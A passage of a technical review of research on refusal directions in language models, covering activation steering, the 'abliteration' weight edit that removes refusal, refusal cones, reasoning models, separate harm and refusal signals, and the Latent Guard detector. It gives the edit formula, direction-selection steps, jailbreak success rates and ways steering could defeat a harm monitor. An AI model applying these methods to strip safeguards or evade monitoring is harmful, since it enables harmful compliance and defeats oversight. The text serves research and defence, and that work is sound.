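In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested how sample size and steering strength interact in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024. They covered 50 behaviours, from formatting habits and personality traits to deception and impressions of famous scientists. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts to elicit it and five to elicit its opposite or a neutral style, then paired every prompt with 20 questions to make 200 examples. The steering vector was the difference between the two sets' mean activations at one fixed layer.

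They then recomputed the vectors from different numbers of examples and tried each vector at a range of strengths. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait, and separately for coherence and relevance to the question.

Vectors from small samples worked best at low strengths and got worse as the strength rose. Vectors from larger samples kept improving, and text quality collapsed only at higher strengths. Bas and Novak conclude that about 10 examples are enough to capture the direction, and that 100 or more reduce the noise, which allows stronger steering before text quality collapses.

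The sampling formula could explain this. Suppose that text breaks down once the total push reaches a certain length, whichever way it points. With a ratio of 5 and ten examples per side, the push along the trait direction is only 71% of that length, because sampling error also pushes sideways. With 100 examples per side the figure is 95%, so the usable push is about a third larger. The real threshold surely depends on direction as well, but the qualitative pattern matches.

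The formula also fits their observation that the raw difference between the positive and negative averages shrank as the sample grew, while steering improved. In the formula, the length of r falls from 1.41 times ‖δ‖ at ten examples to 1.05 times at 100, entirely because the error shrinks. A long vector from a small sample may therefore be long mainly because it is noisy.

Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak also found no relation between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well the vector steered (a correlation of −0.045). This doesn't contradict the formula, in which a larger ‖δ‖ means a better estimate. The formula concerns separation relative to spread, and it predicts only how accurately the builder finds the direction. A model may respond weakly even to a direction that the builder has found almost exactly.

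The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The published curves for sample size cover only one persona, a vegan, and Bas and Novak give no table of scores for the other 49 behaviours. They do not specify whether "10 examples" means ten per side or ten in total, which would give a cosine of 0.71 or 0.58 respectively in the illustration. The examples in the full set are not independent, because they come from only five prompts per side. Making a model talk like a vegan is also different from making it stop refusing.

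### Harmful compliance against sample size

At least two studies have varied the number of examples and measured the effect on harmful requests. Both used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and requests from AdvBench, and their results seem at first to disagree.

Xu and colleagues, whose method moves activations across a classifier's boundary, reached an attack success rate close to 100% with five harmful and five harmless requests. They averaged results over five random subsets of their training data at each sample size, and the results at this size varied little between subsets. Representation Engineering, which they tested for comparison, scored zero with one training example.

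In the other study, *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a small number of pairs gave a low success rate and damaged text. They wrote 90 pairs of harmful and harmless questions with similar sentence structure, ten for each of nine themes. For each model they kept only the pairs in which it refused the harmful question and answered the harmless one. They then subtracted the activations within each pair. The steering vector kept the average value of each entry that varied little from pair to pair, with all other entries set to zero. Subtracting this vector at every layer raised the success rate on 520 AdvBench requests from 0.39% to 96.92%, and from 0.77% to 95.96% in the 13-billion-parameter version. GPT-4 scored the responses, and a manual check followed.

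Those high figures depend on having enough pairs. Li, Wang and colleagues explain that a variance estimated from a few pairs is unreliable, so the selection lets in entries unrelated to safety. With two pairs, an entry can look stable because its two values happen to be close, and among thousands of entries this will happen to many of them. Their method needs more data than a plain average because it has to estimate each entry's spread as well as its mean.

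The scoring probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of sample size only by searching for refusal phrases, which lets garbled text count as a success. Li, Wang and colleagues report that too few pairs can produce garbled text. In their sensitivity tests, the smaller model's failures were often one word repeated over and over, and the larger model's were often gibberish. Xu and colleagues also report GPT-4 scores, but only for vectors trained on all 140 requests per side, so those scores don't measure how well five requests per side work.

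Scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues also ran an earlier version of the other group's method under the same keyword rule, and it did much worse than their own at every sample size. Neither study varied the sample size for the plain difference-in-means method that Arditi and colleagues used, and both tested a model from 2023.

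## Removing the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues turned the difference-in-means into a practical attack by using it to switch off refusal in 13 chat models. The models came from five families (Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Qwen and Yi were trained to refuse using example answers, and Gemma and the Llama models using preferences between answers. In each model, removing a single direction from the residual stream stopped most refusals.

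### Choosing the direction

Arditi and colleagues compared the candidate vectors by the quick first-token estimate of refusal mentioned earlier. Let P be the total probability that the model gives to the tokens that usually open its refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". The refusal score is

score = ln(P / (1 − P))

A score of 0 means a 50% chance of refusal, and a score of −4.2 means about 1.5%. The chosen direction was the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest average score on harmful requests, among those that met three conditions: the candidate came from the first four-fifths of the layers, ablating it barely changed the next-token probabilities on harmless requests, and adding it raised the average score on those requests above 0.

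Ablation passed easily in every model. The average score on harmful requests fell to −4.2 in Qwen 72B, the least affected model, and to −14.4 in Gemma 2B, the most affected. Addition was less consistent. It raised the score on harmless requests to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, which is near-certain refusal, but to only 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, a refusal probability of about 53%. A direction that is excellent for removing refusal can therefore be mediocre for causing it, and this can vary between models in the same family.

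### The two tests

In the main test, Arditi and colleagues gave each model the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction at every layer and token lowered refusal rates, and Llama Guard 2 classified many of the answers as unsafe. The reverse test used 100 harmless instructions. Adding the vector at a single layer, at its original length, made the models refuse these too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, a steered Gemma model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

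Arditi and colleagues conclude from these results that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The experiments support these terms only as descriptions of what happens under intervention. The direction is "necessary" in that the models mostly stopped refusing the test requests when nothing could be represented along it, and "sufficient" in that they mostly began refusing harmless requests when someone added the vector. The experiments do not show that a model refuses exactly when the direction is present, or that nothing else matters.

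Neither test can show that r is the only direction refusal depends on. Ablation can show that r is necessary, but other directions may be necessary too, just as a car needs both fuel and a spark to start. Even if adding r is sufficient to cause refusal, ablating another direction s could also stop refusal, because adding r may cause later layers to write s.

Arditi and colleagues chose the direction by searching for a vector that passed versions of both tests, so it is unsurprising that the vector also passed them on new requests. Finding such a vector in every model they tried is more informative. They call the study more of "an existence proof" than a careful account of how best to extract the direction.

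A separate experiment gives some evidence that the refusal direction plays a part in the model's ordinary behaviour. It ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B in three forms: as written, with an adversarial suffix that defeats refusal, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations at the last token aligned strongly with the refusal direction in the plain and random-suffix runs, but with the adversarial suffix the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the direction normally attended to the text of the request, and the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to itself. An attack that changes only the prompt can therefore suppress the same direction that ablation removes, though this experiment covered only one small model and one suffix.

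### The same attack as an edit to the weights

Ablation does not have to happen while the model runs. Let W be any matrix that writes to the residual stream, which means the embedding table and the output matrix of each attention and MLP block. Arditi and colleagues replace it with

W' = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

This subtracts the component along r̂ from every column of W, just as ablation does to an activation. The same subtraction applies to any bias vectors (constants that a block adds to its output).

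The proof that the two methods are equivalent is short. Suppose that the stream x has no component along r̂, and that a block is about to add Wt to it, where t is the block's internal input. Ablating r̂ after the addition gives

(x + Wt) − r̂(r̂ᵀ(x + Wt)) = x + (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t = x + W't

because r̂ᵀx is zero. The edited block would have produced the same result with no ablation. Editing the embedding table ensures that x starts without a component along r̂, and each edited block keeps it that way, so the argument carries through to the last layer. The proof covers ablation at every layer and token. It does not cover adding a vector.

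Editing the weights to remove the refusal direction, which practitioners call abliteration, is more convenient for the user than steering activations at run time. The edited model is an ordinary set of weights, so it runs in standard software and anyone can copy it without supplying steering code.

### The HarmBench results

The HarmBench figures at the start of this reference come from edited weights, so by this proof they also apply to ablation at run time. The table gives the share of the 159 standard requests that led to harmful compliance, according to HarmBench's classifier. The last column gives the results for GCG, an attack that searches for a new adversarial suffix for each request.

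| Model | Unmodified | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt | GCG, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | not reported |

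One edit worked as well on Qwen as a separate suffix search for each request. It did worse than the search on Llama-2 with its system prompt, and it nearly failed on the two larger Llama-2 models.

Llama-2's default system prompt instructs the model at length to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes it as a helpful assistant. To test whether this wording explains the difference in attack success between the models, Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models. Success rates fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% for one and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the other. They then ran 12 system-prompt conditions on both 7B models. Llama-2's success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen's averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. They conclude that Llama-2 may respond more to system prompts.

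The edited Llama-2 7B cannot write along r̂, yet with its default system prompt it still failed to give a harmful answer to 77% of requests. Some of these may have been poor answers, but without the prompt the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests, which suggests that most of the failures were refusals. If so, a system prompt can make this model refuse without using the refusal direction.

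### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the single-direction account in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used Refusal Direction Optimization, which searches for refusal directions with gradient descent. The search starts from a random vector and adjusts it to meet three goals: ablating the vector should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

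They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on JailbreakBench and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which takes into account how specific and convincing an answer is. Ablating the new directions was about as effective as ablating the difference-in-means direction. Subtracting them at one layer was more effective on average, although the search had not trained them for subtraction.

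The larger claim concerns regions rather than single vectors. A cone with basis directions b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another, contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

In two dimensions the cone is a quarter of a plane. It excludes negative coefficients because moving backwards along a refusal direction weakens refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised the basis so that every direction in the cone would work, then drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Within Qwen 2.5, larger models supported more dimensions, possibly because a wider residual stream has room for more directions at right angles to each other.

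Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Ablating one leaves the other's component unchanged at that point in the residual stream, but the next layer takes the altered stream as input and may then add less of the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one reduced the other's presence in later layers. The two may therefore be successive steps in the same process.

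They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating one leaves the cosine between the other and the activations unchanged at every layer. They still found several refusal directions that were independent of the difference-in-means and of each other. Each new direction was weaker than the last, though all did clearly better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each direction added to the ablation, and combinations of four or more beat the difference-in-means. Combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain.

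This is good evidence that the refusal direction is not unique. It is weaker evidence that a model normally uses all these directions to refuse, because gradient descent selects a vector for producing the target output, whether or not the model normally uses it. To address this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for adversarial suffixes that suppress one of the independent directions. They found some, which shows that a prompt can affect the direction, and these suffixes defeated refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Every search for a direction also used the same example refusals and harmful answers as training targets, all generated by models steered with the difference-in-means direction. This may have made the directions less distinct than they could have been.

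The cones change little for an attacker, since removing one well-chosen direction already works on many models. They matter more to a defender, because protecting a model against the removal of one known direction would leave others to attack.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline safe requests, for instance because a question is incomplete or asks a text model to watch a video. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice and questions that treat the model as human. For each category, they used 32 requests that should be declined and 32 ordinary ones, on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

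The directions were clearly different. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between the directions for two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling error cannot explain this, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.95 or higher.

When Joad and colleagues added the vectors, however, the effects were much the same. On a balanced set of 200 requests, nearly every vector made the models refuse almost everything, harmful or not. The steered answers differed mainly in wording. Vectors from incomplete requests made the models express confusion, while those from professional advice produced disclaimers. Joad and colleagues conclude that all 11 directions act as one shared control over refusal.

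The directions have similar effects, but "nearly identical" overstates the similarity. That conclusion rests partly on tests at strengths so high that differences between the directions could not show. At a lower strength, vectors that made Gemma refuse 98% or 99% of harmful requests differed in how many harmless requests they made it refuse, from 56% to 82%.

Ablation produced much larger differences between the directions. Joad and colleagues pooled the harmful requests from all categories that each model normally refused, then used a classifier called WildGuard to count how many the model stopped refusing. The last row is for a direction computed from requests sampled across all 11 categories.

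| Ablated direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 11 single-category directions | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Best single-category direction | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Direction from all categories mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A mixed sample probably works better because averaging over many categories dilutes what is particular to each and keeps what they share. The table also fits the earlier point that ablation is more sensitive than addition to errors in the direction.

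Joad and colleagues report two findings that are hard to reconcile. Ablating their general safety direction made refusals collapse on safety-related categories, yet the same direction reversed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals in the pooled set, about two-thirds of which came from those categories. The choice of layer may explain some of the weak results, since they fixed one layer and token position per model for every direction, whereas Arditi and colleagues tuned both for their vector.

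Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part directly by using sparse autoencoders on Gemma. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared on all 11 lists. This overlap supports the idea of a common core, but it is probably inflated because ten of the categories drew on the same pool of harmless requests. A feature that merely detects something about that pool could appear on all ten of their lists.

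Together, the two studies correct the explanation of the original attack but do not overturn the finding that it works. Refusal has several directions with overlapping effects, and one direction often captures enough of those effects that removing it disables refusal.

### Reasoning models

The 13 original models began answering immediately, but many open-weight models released since then write out a chain of thought before the final answer. The decision to refuse could come at any point in that reasoning, so removing a direction measured at the end of the prompt might not be enough.

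*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that ablating a difference-in-means direction in Qwen3-14B, a 2025 reasoning model from Alibaba, gave a 91% attack success rate on JailbreakBench. With the direction added, the model complied with only 1% of harmless instructions. As in the original result, removing the direction suppressed refusal in this model and adding it induced refusal.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared activations on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, asked either openly or as multiple choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, questions that the model mostly refused when asked openly had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions, which it almost never refused, had a cosine of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless text. Changing the format alone moved the activations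 away from the refusal direction. The direction was harder to see in Qwen3-8B, where the ordering was the same but all the values were near zero and few refused questions were available for comparison. The paper measured alignment with the refusal direction rather than attack success, so the result does not show that ablation would fail on Qwen3-8B.

The broadest test on reasoning models is *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025). It covers Qwen3-8B, two small models trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety rules before answering.

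They first measured how much the chain of thought affects the answer. For each of 1,946 requests, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain, then scored every answer from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. Scores varied much less among answers that shared a chain than among answers from different chains. In GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation among answers from the same chain was only 0.003, so the score was nearly fixed by the time the model finished reasoning.

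In one of the DeepSeek models, the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model complied. For a request about identity theft, the compliance score averaged 0.98 over 15 attempts when the first sentence showed the model trying to work something out for itself, and 0.00 when it showed someone asking the model for help. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the other DeepSeek model. GPT-OSS-20B settled on complying or refusing more gradually as it reasoned.

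Yamaguchi and colleagues then computed refusal directions from requests that the models consistently refused and requests that they consistently answered. They averaged activations over the template tokens at the end of the prompt for one version and over the whole chain of thought for another. Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models, and it typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. In one example, the original GPT-OSS-20B cited a policy in its chain of thought and concluded that it must refuse. After ablation, it looked for a legitimate interpretation of the request and then answered it.

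GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer contains many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Ablation can still work in principle, because all the experts write to the same residual stream, where ablation acts. An attacker editing the weights would have to edit every expert. Ablation could also change which experts process a token, and this might contribute to the loss of ability, although Yamaguchi and colleagues do not test it.

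A later experiment in *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of steering the answer from that of steering the reasoning, using the DeepSeek model built on Llama. Steering only the answer, with the model's original chain of thought left in place, reversed 39% of refusals. Removing the chain of thought raised this to 70%, which suggests that the reasoning had been reinforcing the refusal. When the model wrote a new chain of thought under steering, steering reversed 94% of refusals. The new reasoning retained 48% of that effect after the steering stopped.

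Yang and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought makes reasoning models more robust to interventions on activations alone. That protection depends on the attacker leaving the original reasoning in place, which someone running their own copy has no reason to do, so 94% is the more relevant figure for that attacker. However, it counts reversed refusals, whereas the less reliable results of Yamaguchi and colleagues also reflect how specific and convincing the answers were, so a model could do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

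## The model's judgment of harm and its decision to refuse

Arditi and colleagues conceded that their refusal direction might represent danger instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the activation at the last token of the user's request mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, while the activation at the last template token, just before the answer begins, mainly reflects whether the model will refuse. They tested chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

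### The two token positions

Zhao and colleagues first gave three models harmful requests from AdvBench, with the template tokens that follow each request deleted. All three refused less often, as measured by refusal phrases in their responses.

| Model | With closing template tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

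The template tokens are the same for every request, so deleting them removes no information about what the user wants. Zhao and colleagues infer that the models form much of their refusal while processing those tokens. Another possible explanation is that the prompt looks unfinished without the marker that ends the user's turn, so the model continues the text instead of answering it. In one published example, Llama-2 responded to a request about manipulating people with a piece on the psychology of stage magic. The keyword rule counts that response as acceptance, though it is hardly harmful compliance.

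The next experiment used cases where harm and refusal come apart. At each layer and position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it answered. They then scored every other activation x by

s = cos(x, refused harmful average) − cos(x, answered harmless average)

A positive s means x is closer to the refused harmful requests. This score was applied to the models' mistakes. Many of the harmful requests the models answered came from Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 types of unsafe request. The harmless requests they refused came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words. Llama-3 refused one about how to "strangle" options, an investment strategy.

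| Type of mistake | Closer group at the request's last token | Closer group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The mistakes therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's response at the end of the template. This held on average in all three models, though in Llama-2 the grouping by response appeared only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues also checked the two tokens before the end of the request and the template tokens in between. Both types of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the request's last token.

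The choice of examples may explain part of the result for harmful requests. Models accept more requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench when the closing tokens are left out, so the team could find accepted examples there for the comparison at the request's last token. The average for refused harmful requests came from the same two collections, so similar wording could have made the activations similar. The result for harmless requests is harder to explain this way, because the refused XSTest questions moved from one group to the other between the two token positions.

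### Reply inversion

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, both at the request's last token. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for accepted requests from the average for refused ones, both at the last template token. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for harmless requests made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in the other two models.

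A steered model might refuse because it treats the request as dangerous or because the vector makes refusal words more likely, so these refusals don't show how each direction works. Reply inversion separates the two explanations by making "Certainly" the correct response to a harmful request and "No" the correct response to a harmless one.

For the harmless request "how to kill the lights in my room", the test prompt states that the user wants to do this, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. An unsteered model should answer "No". Zhao and colleagues found that, for harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as expected if that direction makes the request seem dangerous to the model. Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No", as expected if it only makes refusing words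 more likely.

The pattern also held for harmful requests. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction mostly left it at "Certainly". Subtracting the refusal direction also tended to produce "Certainly" for harmless requests, which makes little sense as a judgment about harm but would be expected if the subtraction pushed the model towards agreeable words.

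The harmfulness direction leads to refusals in ordinary prompts and to "Certainly" in this one, so it cannot simply make a fixed set of words more likely. The two directions are harder to compare, because Zhao and colleagues applied them to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to the whole input, including the closing template tokens. They also worded the question differently for different models, because some models ignored it and answered the original request. They describe the study as an existence proof that harmfulness can be separated from refusal and do not claim to have mapped how models encode either one.

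### Steering the judgment instead of the refusal

The separation suggests two targets for an attacker. Steering against refusal can leave the judgment of harm in place, as the reply inversion results show directly for subtraction. Steering the judgment would act earlier in the sequence, before the template tokens where refusal mostly forms. It might also remove warnings from the answer if those depend on the model treating the request as dangerous, but this is an inference. Zhao and colleagues steered harmful requests towards "harmless" only in the reply inversion task, where the model gave a one-word answer, so their results don't show whether it would have carried out the requests, or how well.

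Their results also suggest that the model's judgment of harm is harder to attack than its decision to refuse. They computed separate harmfulness directions for categories such as hate, adult content and political campaigning, and tested them on requests from the hate category in Qwen2. Subtracting the hate direction made the model call all of these requests harmless, as did subtracting the adult-content direction. The political-campaigning direction worked on only 32% of them, and the average of all the categories' directions worked on 52%. The refusal directions were much more alike. The hate category's refusal direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.6 for its harmfulness direction. One refusal vector may therefore work for many kinds of request, while an attack on the judgment of harm might need several vectors.

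Zhang and Sun (2025) ran the closest test of harmful compliance in *Differentiated Directional Intervention*. They computed what they call a harm detection direction and a refusal execution direction, then intervened on one or both at a single layer of Llama-2 7B. Llama Guard 3 scored responses to the first two collections in the table, and StrongREJECT's evaluator scored responses to the third from 0 to 1.

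| Intervention | AdvBench success | HarmBench success | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the harm direction only | 11.3% | 35.0% | 0.115 |
| Remove the refusal direction only | 1.3% | 73.0% | 0.369 |
| Both | 96.0% | 92.0% | 0.750 |

Steering the harm direction alone was a weak attack on this model. The combination was much stronger, and its StrongREJECT score suggests that many answers had real content. However, Zhang and Sun chose the steering strengths to maximise the success rate, and their comparison does not score coherence separately. The refusal-only result also needs an explanation, because it rises from 1.3% to 73.0% between two collections with similar requests.

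The two directions' labels also do not clearly separate harm from refusal. The harm direction comes from contrasting harmful requests with general instructions, and the refusal direction from contrasting closely matched harmful and harmless requests. Both contrasts therefore vary harm and refusal together, and the matched pairs arguably isolate harm better.

Another of their results points to overlap between the vectors. Let r̂ be the refusal vector with a length of one, v the harm vector, α the share of the refusal component removed, and β the strength of the harm subtraction. Removing refusal first gives

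x' = x − αr̂(r̂·x) − βv

Subtracting harm first gives the same expression plus αβ(r̂·v)r̂. The order would not matter if the vectors were at right angles, because r̂·v would then be zero. Zhang and Sun found that reversing the order cut the success rate from 97.88% to 2.11%, which they take as evidence that harm detection triggers refusal downstream. But both steps act on the same activation at the same layer, and the model computes nothing between them. If the code follows the published formulas, the drop must come from the overlap between the two vectors. The attack works, but it is poor evidence that harm and refusal have separate directions.

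### Latent Guard

If a model still judges a request harmful when it fails to refuse, a defender can detect that judgment. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which compares the activation at the request's last token with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. At each layer, it subtracts the activation's cosine similarity to the harmless average from its cosine similarity to the harmful one. It averages these differences over all layers and flags the request if the result is positive. Each average activation comes from 100 requests. The detector needs no second model and produces its result before the model begins its answer.

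They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B on cases that the chat models had handled wrongly. Each cell below gives Latent Guard's accuracy in percent, followed by Llama Guard 3's.

| Test cases | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with adversarial suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Harmful, reworded to persuade | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
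| Harmful, in a jailbreak template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless but refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful but answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. Persuasion was its weakest category overall, and Zhao and colleagues found that some persuasive prompts lowered the harm score itself. The detector seems to keep working after harmful fine-tuning. When they trained a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers they had generated by steering, it began to accept new harmful requests, but its harm scores hardly changed.

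Latent Guard did worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot, than on these test sets. Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2% of the unsafe messages in ToxicChat and cleared 92.6% of the safe ones. The Qwen2 version of Latent Guard caught 34.0% and cleared 80.1%, while the Llama-2 version caught 72.7% but cleared only 35.3%.

The Qwen2 version caught 39.5% of the hateful text in an OpenAI moderation dataset, while Llama Guard 3 caught 74.7%. Adding about 50 harmful examples from the same domain raised the Qwen2 version's rate to 91.9%. The moderation results cover only harmful categories, so they don't show how many false alarms the extra examples caused.

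These experiments cover prompt attacks and fine-tuning but not steering. An attacker who subtracted the harmfulness direction at the request's last token would lower the score that Latent Guard uses. A user with a private copy of the model would not run the detector, so the detector is more relevant to a company that hosts a model and lets customers steer it.

A signal that detects harmful prompts accurately can also be imprecise for steering. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies prefilling, an attack that writes the opening words of the model's answer, on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A monitor that read the harm signal caught every attacked harmful prompt with no false positives. At the best settings, adding the harm direction during the answer restored refusal on 71% to 83% of harmful prompts, but it also caused refusals on 40% to 50% of harmless ones.

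### Harm or topic

Like the refusal vectors described earlier, the harmfulness direction could partly represent a request's topic, because Zhao and colleagues drew most of their harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca and XSTest. If it does, one would also expect the differences between categories and the detector's errors on unfamiliar data.

Reply inversion cannot show whether a vector carries the model's judgment of harm or only the topic. If a vector carried only the topic of burglary, adding it to the request about turning off the lights might make the model treat the request as part of a break-in, and the model would then reasonably answer "Certainly". The XSTest result has a similar weakness. A question about strangling options is harmless, but it is also about finance, so a topic detector would classify it correctly too.

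Pairs matched by subject would give better evidence. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a study of safety across languages, partly achieves this by replacing the harmful phrases in 385 AdvBench requests with harmless ones, keeping sentence structure and length the same. Linear classifiers separated the harmful and harmless versions with a score of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, in all but the languages with the least training data. Wording differences such as sentence length therefore cannot account for the signal. However, a new phrase can also change the topic, and the study read the activations at the end of the template, where Zhao and colleagues locate refusal.

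A more decisive experiment would compute the harmfulness direction from same-subject pairs at the request's last token, then test it in reply inversion on an unrelated subject. For now, the evidence best supports the reading that the models have several related danger signals, each partly tied to a kind of harm. The cosine of 0.6 between categories is far higher than unrelated topics would produce, but the weak transfer from political campaigning to hate is evidence against a single, general concept of harm.

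The contrast with refusal may also be smaller than it looks. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of 0.89 between refusal directions, while Joad and colleagues found much lower values. But Joad and colleagues included refusals unrelated to danger, and their safety-related directions were closer to one another. Zhao and colleagues' finding may therefore apply only to refusals of harmful requests.

### Later evidence for the separation

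Models seem to recognize harm before safety training, which then adds refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares base models, trained only to predict text, with their chat versions in 18 pairs from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The base models' attention updates already distinguished harmful from harmless inputs, especially in early layers. In the chat versions, the MLP blocks contributed more to refusal on harmful inputs than on harmless ones, and this difference was larger than in the base model in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of that contribution in the base models and 64% in the chat versions. These results support a sequence from recognition to refusal, but they concern components and depth in the network, not the two token positions.

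Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extracted directions at the same two positions. They found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, but only at some depths. In Llama-3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaked a little over a third of the way through the layers and fell in the late layers. Zhao and colleagues got their strongest steering effects from layers between about a quarter and a half of the way through, where Chua and colleagues found the directions most alike. Steering along one direction in those layers would therefore also push along the other.

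Chua and colleagues then measured both signals in successful prompt attacks. Persona prompts, which tell the model to play an unrestricted character, kept the harm signal but suppressed refusal. Disguising the request as a coding task suppressed both. Requests reworded by another language model produced a low harm signal and an active refusal signal, yet the model still complied, which is hard to explain if the refusal direction alone determines whether it refuses. In the persona and reworded cases, the harm signal was strong again within the first 32 tokens of the answer, too late to stop it.

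A different extraction method gives less consistent support for two separate mechanisms. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) isolated a recognition direction by switching off the attention heads most responsible for refusal. They then isolated a refusal direction from the difference between the normal and altered runs. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two directions were strongly opposed in early layers and nearly perpendicular in deep ones. Being nearly perpendicular is weak evidence of two mechanisms on its own, since random directions in a space this large are also nearly perpendicular.

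Their steering test is more informative. They pushed 100 ambiguous prompts towards the harmful end of the recognition direction, counted how often the model interpreted the prompt as malicious, and recorded what it did in those cases.

| Model | Prompts read as malicious | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 93.8% |

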